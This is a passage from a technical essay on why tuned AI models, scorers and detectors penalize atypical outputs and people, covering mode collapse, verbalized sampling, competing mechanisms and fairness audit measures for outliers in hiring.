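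The result also depends heavily on β. The same 60–40 preference for tea cuts coffee's share from 99% to 63% at β = 0.1, and to 3% at β = 0.05. A weak KL term can thus make the model almost always give the answer with the higher reward, whether or not it is typical, even when only a modest majority prefers it.

Even small errors in the reward can have this effect. Suppose two jokes are equally good and equally common, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.5 points higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal model tells that joke 99.3% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites theoretical work by GX-Chen and others in which common combinations of rewards and KL terms produce similarly concentrated outputs.

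This account predicts that models' answers still narrow when α is zero, but onto whichever answers happen to score highest. That might explain GPT-5.5's frequent choice of Valparaíso as a random city better than typicality does, since people surely write about London or Tokyo more often. This isn't conclusive, because people asked for a random city may avoid the obvious ones, and a base model could have learned to do the same.

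### Narrowing during supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning involves no choice between two answers, so α has no direct influence on it. The model learns to imitate examples, and if those are alike, its answers will be too. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from only two other models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is why it lost so much diversity, and that Instruct regained some because its examples came from a wider range of sources. Diversity did not return when Think answered without reasoning first, so the format of its responses does not cause the narrowing.

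In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied 15 tasks in which every allowed answer is equally good, such as rolling a die or naming a random digit. They introduced each request in 100 ways, some playful and some formal. The base models' choices depended heavily on the introduction. One introduction led mostly to 7s, for instance, and another to 1s. After supervised fine-tuning, all 100 introductions led to nearly the same mix of answers.

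That mix closely resembled one that the base model already gave for one of the introductions. The researchers picked the closest match out of 100, so some resemblance was likely by chance, but the fine-tuned mixes were much closer to that match than many of the base model's own mixes were. In most of the tasks, preference tuning and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the most common answers. Either a positive α or small errors in the reward would produce this later sharpening.

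Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. Skobelev and his coauthors measured collision probability, which is how often two independent answers to the same question match. For the three jokes, it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 in the base model and about 0.85 at γ = 5. The researchers compared four chatbots with people who had answered the same survey questions. Three of the chatbots gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough of the human answers, all four gave matching answers about as often as people did.

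On a collection of programming problems, some models started above the human level and others below it, and fine-tuning moved them all toward it. The diversity of the examples therefore matters more than the method. A preference for typical answers could still enter indirectly, because some of Instruct's examples came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences.

### A shared shift inside the network

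Preference tuning can also damage a model so badly that it repeats a single word. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the vector h that a language model uses to score each possible next word v. The score is u_v · h, where u_v is the model's vector for v. During training, h shifted by nearly the same vector b at every position, in both preferred and rejected responses.

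A ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A shift that lowers both by about the same amount therefore hardly affects the loss, so training does little to stop the shift from growing. But the shift also adds u_v · b to the score of every word v. If a word normally scores 20 points below the model's first choice and the shift raises it by 25 points relative to that choice, it gets the highest score. Since the shift is almost the same at every position, the word can also score highest at the positions that follow.

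After training, one Llama 2 model picked the best of four responses to driving situations in 99.5% of new cases. But 96% of the texts it wrote were degenerate, and almost all of its output was the fragment "textt". The same training made 14 of 17 base models collapse in this way or into variants of one word.

Li and colleagues also showed that the shift causes the collapse. Adding it to an untuned model made the same fragment dominate the output on every test prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the collapsed model's word scores reduced the share of degenerate texts from 100% to zero on 60 prompts.

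This mechanism does not depend on raters preferring typical text, so it predicts the same collapse if α is zero. It can even favor a very unusual output, since the base model had ranked "textt" far below its preferred tokens. But the collapse came from a loss that keeps widening the preferred response's lead until it reaches about 42 units of log-likelihood per token, whereas ordinary DPO stops at about 0.3. Ordinary DPO produced a weaker shift and no collapse, even with three times as much training. *ECHO* therefore explains how some preference tuning breaks a model, but probably not why a working chatbot keeps giving the same good answer, such as the same joke.

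To isolate the effect of α, one could tune two copies of a model on preference datasets of equal size and quality. The preferred answers would be more typical than the rejected ones in the first dataset, as they usually are, and equally typical on average in the second. If raters' preference for familiar answers causes the narrowing, the copy tuned on the second dataset should keep more of its diversity. If both copies narrow equally, something else is the cause.

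### Temperature and verbalized sampling

If tuning only raised the base model's probabilities to the power γ, the effect would be easy to reverse. Sampling at temperature T raises the tuned model's probabilities to the power 1/T, so setting T = γ would restore the base model's proportions among equally good answers. It would also change the quality factor from exp(r_true/β) to exp(r_true/(βγ)), which would weaken the preference for good answers over bad ones.

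In practice, a model applies temperature to one token at a time, which creates another problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a few tokens often have most of the probability, followed by a long tail of suitable and unsuitable tokens. A higher temperature moves probability to both. Cutting off the tail removes unsuitable tokens but also many suitable ones, and these losses compound with each token. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the good texts remain possible.

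Zhang and colleagues proposed a different solution, verbalized sampling, which changes the request. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of a single joke, then picks one, perhaps at random according to those probabilities. A collapsed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but its most typical answer to a request for five still contains five different jokes.

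They prove that even a fully collapsed model could reproduce the base model's probabilities this way if it states them accurately. In one test, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the frequencies of the state names in a large collection of training text. When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

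The table gives average diversity scores across several models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that asking a model for a list of answers with their probabilities yields 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one answer at a time. A list without probabilities achieves most of that gain, from 59% for stories to 89% for jokes. Adding the probabilities made more difference when people rated how dissimilar pairs of texts were on a scale from 1 to 4. For stories, the average rating was 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with probabilities.

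After DPO, Tulu 3 kept 24% of the base model's diversity with single requests and 67% with verbalized sampling, so the tuned model could still produce much of the variety it no longer showed by default. This doesn't confirm that raters' preference for typical text caused the narrowing, because verbalized sampling should work on any collapsed model that can still produce other answers.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every answer the model could think of. The score is the total quality of the distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. With 200 answers to each open-ended prompt, GPT-4o scored 24.8% with the plain request and 19.6% when it also had to give probabilities. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 26.1% and 23.8%. With the original wording of verbalized sampling,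 Llama scored 25.5% and GPT-4o scored 17.5%, no better than with the plain request.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues asked for lists of five, while Liu and colleagues allowed longer lists, which may give a plain request more chance to produce unusual answers. The later study's score also ignores how often each answer appears, so it cannot show whether asking for stated probabilities brings a model closer to the base model's proportions. But for someone who wants many different good answers, asking for a long list seems to work at least as well as asking for probabilities.

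On average across the 18 models in the study, 50 answers to a prompt included about 14 distinct ones when the model gave one answer per request and 28 when it listed as many as it could. Average quality, however, fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers got worse further down the list. These quality scores came from a reward model. If it favors frequent words, as some reward models do, it may have given the later answers lower scores partly because they were unusual.

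## Whether the cases share a mechanism

Five mechanisms could produce an atypicality penalty, and a single system may contain several of them. For example, a chatbot's range of jokes could narrow because raters liked familiar jokes, because the reward model started as a language model that favored common words, or because tuning magnified a trivial difference in reward. Telling these explanations apart requires cases where they predict different results.

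### Five candidate mechanisms

Models may penalize atypical inputs because they learn from human raters who prefer the familiar. If so, people should show the penalty too, and the only AI systems that show it should be those trained on human judgments. Zhang and colleagues supported the prediction about people when they estimated positive typicality weights from human ratings of equally correct answers. But CLIPScore does not learn from human preferences, and it still failed to choose the correct image over a typical wrong one in about 70% of PROTOBIAS items.

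Language models that act as judges also favor model-written text more than people do. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five language models chose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same products, papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. If the models had copied the preferences of people like these judges, they would have favored the human-written descriptions.

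A second possibility is that scores inherit word probabilities from a pretrained model. If so, changing the base model while keeping the preference data fixed should shift scores toward words to which the new base model assigns higher probability. Christian and colleagues confirmed this for words about values in reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but not for common words in general. Awuni and colleagues found that adjusting for likelihood reduced AI judges' preference for their own model family by 61%.

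Inheritance explains other results less well. The retriever Contriever ranked human text above machine text before training on any relevance labels. Nine of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested favored human-written texts in African American Language (AAL), although AAL is harder for language models to predict. In generators, inheritance alone would keep equally good answers in the same proportions as in the base model, but tuned models lost most of their diversity.

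If a model shrinks scores toward the average, good atypical items should score too low and poor ones too high. Li and colleagues confirmed part of this in hiring. Applicants favored only by the algorithm with an exploration bonus did at least as well as those favored only by the supervised learning algorithm, even though the supervised algorithm had ranked the first group lower. Nobody has checked whether weak, unusual applicants scored too high. Ideal shrinkage is also correct on average, so applicants with lower estimates should do worse as a group. If the lower-ranked group really did as well, the supervised algorithm probably made a further error, such as pulling their scores toward an average that was too low for people like them.

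A model can also learn from its training labels to use typical features as a shortcut for judging quality. If so, the penalty should shrink when those features no longer distinguish good training examples from bad ones. Huang and colleagues tested this in search by changing only the negative examples, which greatly reduced the bias toward machine text on average. Training on pairs of equally good texts could similarly separate the shortcut from raters' taste for the familiar, since only the taste should remain. Zhang and colleagues matched their pairs only on correctness, so their typicality weight could reflect both the shortcut and the taste.

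Finally, optimization can amplify a small existing preference, even when no person rates the outputs. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which language models trained on automatically checked answers became more likely to succeed on the first try, but their correct answers narrowed around those the base model was already likely to produce. This narrowing could reduce the chance of at least one success in many tries. The paper's own experiments set the weight of the KL term to zero, so that term can't have caused the narrowing there. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same tendency in reinforcement learning generally, where systems often settle on a few of many equally rewarded solutions.

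Repeated selection can have a similar effect. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated training in rounds, with a filter that kept samples close to a reference. When each round replaced the earlier data, the rarest component vanished in runs with 100 or 300 samples and nearly vanished with 500. Keeping the earlier data slowed the loss but didn't prevent it.

But narrowing is not inevitable. Versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept most of their diversity, and Skobelev and colleagues found that some models' answers varied more than people's.

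In the table, "supported" means that a test result matched the mechanism's prediction, even if the mechanism explains only part of the penalty. "Contradicted" means that a test result was the opposite of the prediction, or that the system lacks a part the mechanism needs.

| Case | Raters prefer the familiar | Inherited word probabilities | Shrinkage | Label shortcuts | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
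| Hiring models | Untested | Contradicted | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Language-model judges | Contradicted | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Search models | Untested | Contradicted | Untested | Supported | Untested |
| Reward models, words and style | Untested | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reward models, dialect | Untested | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Untested |
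| Image scorers | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Untested | Supported |
| Generators | Supported | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Supported |

No mechanism has support in more than two cases, and 22 of the 35 combinations of mechanism and case are untested. The systemic rejection that Bommasani and colleagues found doesn't help fill these gaps, because several of the mechanisms could produce it, and it could also occur without any of them. The support for amplification in image scorers comes from an experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues. They adjusted a generator's noise to raise a score, and this turned many pictures of non-White people into pictures of White people.

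### Probability under a reference distribution

A unified account could still hold at a more general level. Perhaps all these systems reward items that are probable under some reference distribution R:

score(x) = quality(x) + α log p_R(x), with α > 0

A hiring model's reference would be current employees, a judge's would be pretraining text, and an image scorer's would be training images. On this view, the five mechanisms are different ways for a system to acquire the same bonus.

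The trouble is that if R can be anything, the account fits every possible scorer. Take any score s(x) over a finite set of items and define

p_R(x) = exp(s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then log p_R(x) = s(x) − log Z, so the scorer rewards high probability under R by construction. Skywork-Llama-8B, for instance, gave higher rewards to political answers with three spaces between words. One could say that it favors typical text relative to a distribution in which triple spacing is common, but this only restates the result.

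The account makes predictions only if someone chooses R before looking at the scores. One natural choice for a judge is its own output distribution. A judge should then favor its own model's text more than other judges do, because that text is especially probable under its own distribution. Żatuchin tested this with

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

In this equation, y_ij is how often judge j chose the text by model i over the human text. a_i measures how attractive that model's text is to every judge, and b_j measures how much the judge favors machine text in general. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ measures a model's extra preference for its own text.

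For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of description, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would have detected a true five-point effect 97% of the time, but it could easily have missed a two-point effect.

Awuni and colleagues did find a 6.7-point preference for text from the judge's own model family. Their judges compared machine texts with one another, which may expose differences that matter less when one of the texts is human-written. Żatuchin also found a larger own-model effect, 14.8 points, in an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models chose between retrieved passages and generated ones. But a generated passage repeats information the model already contains, so the match in content could explain the preference just as well as the familiar style could.

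The results from Laurito and colleagues would fit the account better if the reference were machine prose in general rather than each judge's own prose, but choosing the reference after seeing the results doesn't test the account. The retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained allow a fairer test, with the training text as R. When they replaced human-written training text with machine rewrites, the preference moved toward machine text in all four comparisons, as the account predicts. But two of the four retrievers trained on human text still favored machine text, so the training distribution predicted the direction of the change but not which text a retriever would prefer.

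### Detectors of AI-written text

Some detectors of AI-written text reverse the usual penalty by penalizing typical writing. Because machine prose tends to be predictable, they treat low perplexity as evidence that a machine wrote the text.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5% of the American essays. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest.

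The two sets of writers differed in more than their first language, so changing the wording of the same essays is a better test. When ChatGPT replaced the TOEFL essays' vocabulary with words more like a native speaker's, perplexity rose and the share that detectors flagged as AI-written fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

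Non-native writing can be less predictable than native writing. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) compared Czech essays by non-native speakers and native schoolchildren. The non-native essays had a higher average log perplexity, 3.48 compared with 3.19. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so, and Czech's complex word forms may leave more room for errors. The researchers found no consistent bias against non-native writers in any of the three types of detector they tested.

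They also ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the English essays from the 2023 study. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The gap is smaller than before but still large, and predictability probably doesn't explain it, because the detector's scores barely correlated with log perplexity (0 to 0.04). Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

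One of the Czech detectors even favored an atypical input. It correctly classified 72% of the schoolchildren's essays as human, but only 42% after the researchers replaced an unusual space character with an ordinary one. They suspect it had learned to associate rare tokens with human authors.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after professional editing. Each document's author and content stayed the same, but editing affected the 13 detectors differently. It raised the share flagged by LastDE+, which uses a language model's probabilities, by 5.8 percentage points. It lowered the share flagged by MAGE, a classifier trained on labeled examples, by 10.7 points. These changes are more informative than the overall error rates, because the researchers used the same unadjusted cutoff for every detector. One of the researchers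 works for the company that supplied the documents.

These results weaken the claim that one bias harms outliers everywhere. A detector and a judge may both give higher scores to predictable text, but a high score from a detector counts against the writer. Predictability also doesn't raise every detector's score. Who is harmed depends on how the score is used, and the training labels can determine whether typical features raise or lower the score.

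### Predictions for unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks can also behave as if they shrink their estimates, without calculating how uncertain they are. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisier photographs. The predictions tended to approach a constant, often close to

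c* = the constant c that minimizes the average of L(c, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct output for training example i and L is the training loss. This constant is the best guess for someone who cannot see the input. With squared error, it is the average of the training labels.

In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible label of a picture, where a correct label earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −4. The system could also decline to answer for 0 points. With ten labels, a random choice earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions moved toward −3.5 for every label and 0 for declining, so the system declined more often. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on constants that the network had learned.

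Reverting to a constant can therefore penalize good unusual items, as shrinkage does. The constant can also be far from a decision cutoff. For example, a hiring network trained without reweighting to distinguish 50 employees from 450 other people would default to 0.1, the share of employees in its training data. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would reject an applicant whose record was so unusual that the score stayed at this default.

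Reward models are different because Bradley–Terry training depends only on differences between scores. A model that gives every response the same score c gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning, so the loss is log 2 whatever the value of c, and no single constant is best. Reversion therefore predicts that a reward model will be worse at telling good unfamiliar responses from bad ones, but not that it will score them lower overall. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were all less accurate on responses translated into AAL. Reversion could explain that loss of accuracy, but not the lower average scores.

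The evidence for language models is thin, since only one of the eight datasets contained text. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs designed to mislead the network. A network can also revert too little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that classifiers' confidence on atypical inputs did not fall enough to match their accuracy.

Unusual wording can still make a language model's estimates less reliable. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) wrote math problems in common and uncommon words and kept 738 pairs that three annotators considered equal in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% in uncommon words. Llama 3.3 70B solved 88.8% and 80.5%. The models were solving problems rather than scoring answers, but a judge that misunderstands unusual wording has poorer evidence of quality, and shrinkage does the most damage when that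 evidence is poor.

### Whether only the symptom is shared

The opposite view is that these systems share only the penalty. A remedy for one would then help another only by chance, and a text's low rank in a search model would not help predict its score from a reward model. Nobody has tested either prediction across all the cases.

Hiring models and image scorers give this view some support. The pymetrics models scored game records rather than text, so they inherited no word probabilities. Raters' tastes cannot explain CLIPScore's errors.

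The cases are less likely to be completely independent when the systems are built from language models. Dense retrievers, reward models, judges and chatbots usually start from models that learned to predict text, so they can represent how predictable a text is. Later training may lead them to favor predictable text, penalize it or ignore it, and optimization may then exaggerate the effect. This would explain why similar systems can favor opposite kinds of text, as retrievers and detectors do. The shared mechanism is only partial, and it does not extend to game records.

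One could test for a shared mechanism by building a retriever, a reward model and a judge from the same base model and giving all three the same matched pairs. If there is one, the versions that rank lower in one system should tend to rank lower in the others, and this agreement should be stronger than among systems built on different base models. The three systems would need unrelated training data, since shared labels could produce the same agreement.

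### An experiment that varies one mechanism at a time

Christian and colleagues changed the base model and held everything else fixed. Researchers could extend this approach to all five mechanisms using math solutions in two formats, A and B, such as a numbered list and a table. Each solution would have a correct and an incorrect version, and both versions would appear in each format.

In the baseline, the base model's training text and the preference data would contain both formats equally often. A program would label the correct solution as better, and solutions in the two formats would be correct equally often. The resulting reward model should have no consistent preference between formats. The researchers would then make one change at a time.

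| Change from the baseline | Mechanism tested | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| People who have practiced reading only format A choose the better solution | Raters prefer the familiar | Format A scores higher for correct and incorrect solutions |
| The base model's training text contains mostly format A | Inherited word probabilities | Format A scores higher for both |
| Only 1% of the preference pairs contain format B | Shrinkage | The gap between correct and incorrect solutions narrows in format B |
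| Format A appears in 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones | Label shortcuts | Format A scores higher for both |
| A generator trains on a small reward for format A, with a weaker KL term | Amplification | The generator uses format A much more often, though the reward is unchanged |

Correct and incorrect solutions must be compared separately, because an average over both could hide shrinkage. The first change also needs a control group that has practiced both formats, since people make mistakes that a program does not. Repeating each test with the formats swapped would cancel any natural advantage of lists over tables.

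For the amplification test, suppose the reference model uses the two formats equally often and the reward model gives format A an extra 0.1 points. The optimal generator then uses A 73% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.02. If a real generator uses A much more often than the optimum for its β, something besides the reward gap and the KL term must be contributing.

Changing one factor at a time would still miss interactions. A base model's preference for A might disappear with balanced labels but persist when A is also a shortcut for correctness. Testing every combination of the first four changes would require 16 reward models, not counting repeats. Pretraining is the most expensive step, so researchers would probably have to use small models, and the relative strength of the mechanisms could differ in large ones.

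## How to measure fairness to outliers

An auditor can measure an atypicality penalty without knowing which mechanism causes it. Most fairness audits compare demographic groups. The simplest standard, statistical parity, requires equal selection rates across groups. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes it as widely used where nobody has objective labels for who deserved selection. But comparing groups can only detect harm to people who share a group, and outliers may have nothing in common except being atypical.

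### Why group tests miss outliers

Trewin made this argument about disability in 2018, using her example of equal selection rates that hide the exclusion of screen-reader users. Testing each kind of disability separately could reveal such a problem, but she considers this impractical because there are too many kinds and too few people with each. Auditors also often don't know who has a disability, because US law bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities and applicants have reason not to disclose them. In a field study that Trewin cites, cover letters disclosing a disability drew 26% fewer positive responses, although the disability was unlikely to affect the person's work.

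In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, the inclusive-design researcher Jutta Treviranus describes human needs as a "human starburst", in which about 80% of the points lie in the central 20% of the space and the other 20% are scattered over the rest, so the center is about 16 times as dense as the periphery. People at the edge have few neighbors and differ from one another as well as from the average.

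Some fairness measures make this worse by weighting each disparity by the size of the group:

weighted disparity = |gap in selection rates| × group's share of the population

If a fairness metric weights each group's gap by the group's share of the population, a 30-point gap for 1% of people counts as 0.3 points. That is less than a one-point gap for half the population, which counts as 0.5. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticize this weighting for neglecting small groups. They instead test whether a gap is larger than sampling noise could plausibly produce.

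Such a test still has little power for very small groups. In Trewin's example, an average applicant has a 2% chance of an interview, so five applicants chosen at random would all fail to get one about 90% of the time. The results of the five excluded applicants alone could therefore easily be due to chance.

Researchers may also merge rare categories to keep their estimates stable. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) does this for variables with many values. Merging is reasonable when comparing men with women, but it can erase the differences that make someone an outlier.

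In *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, Binns and Kirkham (2021) agree with Trewin that disability needs its own approach, because discrimination and data protection law treat it differently from other protected characteristics. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) objects that fairness tests need well-defined traits and do not examine the structures that disadvantage disabled people. For instance, an auditor might check that an online test treats everyone alike without asking whether the job requires such a test.

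Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary standard, uses "statistical discrimination" to mean the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average in the data. Economists use the term differently. Proportional representation in the data cannot solve the problem as the standard defines it. Organizations that follow the standard must therefore obtain disabled people's informed consent to AI-assisted decisions and offer them equivalent alternatives. These requirements could protect someone whom no test has identified as an outlier, but they do not measure whether the system penalizes that person.

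### The typicality slope

The most direct measure is the typicality weight α, estimated by regression:

score = b + c × quality + α × typicality + remainder

If typicality runs from 1 for the least typical tenth of applicants to 10 for the most typical tenth, α = 2 means that an applicant in the most typical tenth gets 18 more points than an equally good one in the least typical tenth. For text, log-likelihood can measure typicality. Zhang and colleagues used it when they estimated α from the HelpSteer ratings.

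A single slope can hide penalties that depend on quality. Shrinkage, for example, lowers the scores of strong unusual applicants and raises those of weak ones, so α could be zero on average. Estimating separate slopes for strong and weak applicants would reveal the difference. Yu and colleagues found a similar cancellation in their audit of résumé scorers. In 6 of 120 tests, the direct effect of gender or race and its indirect effect through the rest of the résumé had opposite signs and left almost no total effect.

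### Acceptance rates for qualified applicants

A slope in scores matters to applicants only if it changes decisions. The second measure is therefore

A(k) = qualified applicants accepted at typicality level k / all qualified applicants at level k

One measure of fairness to outliers adapts equal opportunity, which *I think this is fair* (2025) defines as an equal chance of a favorable outcome for the qualified members of each group. It compares levels of typicality instead of groups, so the auditor does not need to know anyone's disability or race.

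Typicality measures how far someone is from the center, not in which direction. Suppose the least typical tenth contains 100 qualified people, including five screen-reader users whom the system always rejects. If it accepts 60% of the other 95, the group's acceptance rate is 57%, which doesn't show that the system rejected all five screen-reader users.

A(k) also cannot detect systemic rejection, which requires following individuals across applications, and it treats every acceptance as equally valuable. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) applies the economist Amartya Sen's argument that equal resources do not give people equal abilities to live well. For example, an interview without a sign-language interpreter may be worth little to a deaf applicant, but A(k) would still count it as a success.

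### Error and calibration

A third approach checks predictions against outcomes at each level. The simplest version is the share of decisions that were wrong. For systems that predict probabilities, Yuksekgonul and colleagues divide inputs into equally sized atypicality levels and measure calibration error within each:

CE(k) = E[ |P(Y = 1 | p̂) − p̂| ] at level k

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of success, and Y is 1 if the person succeeds. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 70% of the people given a probability of 0.7 succeed. For a simple logistic model, researchers have proved that average overconfidence increases from one atypicality level to the next, and that the increases are larger when there is less training data.

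Neither an error rate nor CE(k) shows who benefits from the mistakes. Taking the absolute value hides whether predictions were too low or too high, so an auditor looking for a penalty also needs the signed difference:

bias(k) = average prediction at level k − actual success rate at level k

If the model predicts success for 45% of unusual applicants on average and 60% succeed, the bias is −15 points.

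Even a perfectly calibrated model can penalize atypical inputs. Suppose half of all unusual applicants are qualified, but the model cannot tell which half and gives each a probability of 0.5. These predictions are calibrated, yet a cutoff of 0.6 rejects every unusual applicant, including the qualified ones. If the model can recognize qualified applicants with usual profiles, they pass the same cutoff that rejects equally qualified unusual applicants.

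### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a standard that compares people instead of groups or levels. Individual fairness requires that for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probability of each decision about person x. D measures how much two people's probabilities differ, and d measures how much the people themselves differ for the task at hand. When the only decisions are acceptance and rejection, one common choice of D is the difference between the acceptance probabilities. If two applicants have acceptance chances of 60% and 42%, D is 0.18, which violates the condition if d is 0.05 but not if d is 0.30.

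How well the condition protects outliers therefore depends on d. If d measures only relevant qualifications, the system cannot give a candidate a much lower chance just because their résumé is unusual. But if d also counts unusual form, outliers are far from everyone else, and the condition barely constrains how the system treats them.

Dwork and colleagues want the metric d to reflect how similar people truly are or, where that is unknown, society's best approximation. They suggest that a regulator might impose d or a civil rights organization might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes an alternative by Ilvento in which a human arbiter helps supply the metric. But an arbiter may find unfamiliar people harder to compare and so judge them less similar than they are.

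Seemingly neutral features can also distort d. In a hiring example from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), the distance between two applicants depends partly on

|experience of i − experience of j| / largest difference in the dataset

If experience is measured in years of paid work, a programmer who spent ten years on volunteer projects would look very different from an equally skilled colleague with ten years of employment. Trewin similarly warns that test-taking time can reflect an applicant's assistive technology.

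Individual fairness also doesn't measure whether decisions are good, since a system that rejects everyone satisfies it. A strict cutoff violates it because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides, with acceptance probabilities of 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by allowing random decisions, then choose the most useful system that meets the condition.

Checking every pair is rarely feasible, since 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) explains that no method based on samples can guarantee that the condition holds for every pair. A random sample of 500 pairs would include each applicant about once on average, so it could easily miss that one unusual person was mistreated.

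### A hypothetical audit

In a hypothetical audit, an employer sorts 1,000 qualified applicants by typicality into ten groups of 100. Its screening software passes 60% of the most typical group and 42% of the least typical. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, and the difference is 18 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 100) ≈ 0.070

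The 95% confidence interval for the difference is therefore about 4 to 32 points. For a ratio, the usual method works with logarithms:

standard error of log ratio = √(0.58/42 + 0.40/60) ≈ 0.143

This gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.93. The audit is good evidence of a gap but does not establish that the true ratio is below 0.80, the threshold in the US four-fifths guideline for demographic groups. If the observed rates stayed the same, the employer would need about 440 qualified applicants per tenth to bring the whole interval below 0.80. With only 50 per tenth, the interval would run from 0.47 to 1.04, so the data would be consistent with no gap.

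Comparing only the first and last tenths leaves out 800 applicants. If the pass rate fell evenly by two percentage points per tenth, a regression across all ten tenths would estimate that decline with an interval of about 0.9 to 3.1 points, which is stronger evidence than the comparison of extremes. But a straight line could understate a penalty that affects only the last tenth, so the audit should report both the regression and the comparison.

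Everything above assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. Suppose the employer relies on managers' ratings instead, and the managers favor typical profiles, as the software does. They recognize all 100 qualified people in the most typical tenth but only 70 of the 100 in the least typical tenth. The software also rejected all 30 of the people they overlook.

| | Most typical tenth | Least typical tenth |
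|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted by the software | 60 | 42 |
| Rated as qualified | 100 | 70 |
| Acceptance rate among those rated qualified | 60% | 60% |

The ratio is now 1.00, so the penalty no longer appears in the audit. This happens because the managers and the software make the same mistakes. If the managers had overlooked 30 people at random, the acceptance rate among the other 70 would still have been about 42%.

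The slope has the same weakness. Suppose that score = quality + α × typicality, while the managers' rating = quality + m × typicality. Substituting the rating for quality gives

score = rating + (α − m) × typicality

If the managers favor typical people as strongly as the software does, m = α and the measured slope is zero.

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how judgments of "cultural fit" can keep a workforce uniform and how recruiters favor graduates of prestigious institutions. Employees closer to their managers may also get better evaluations. These judgments feed into later hiring data, so hiring software may learn from the same ratings that an auditor uses to check it.

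### Missing outcomes, rare people and the choice of reference

Employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Suppose the least typical tenth in the audit contains 200 applicants, and the software accepted 55 of them, of whom 42 proved qualified. If nobody evaluates the 145 it rejected, the acceptance rate for qualified applicants could be anywhere from 22%, if all 145 were qualified, to 100%, if none were.

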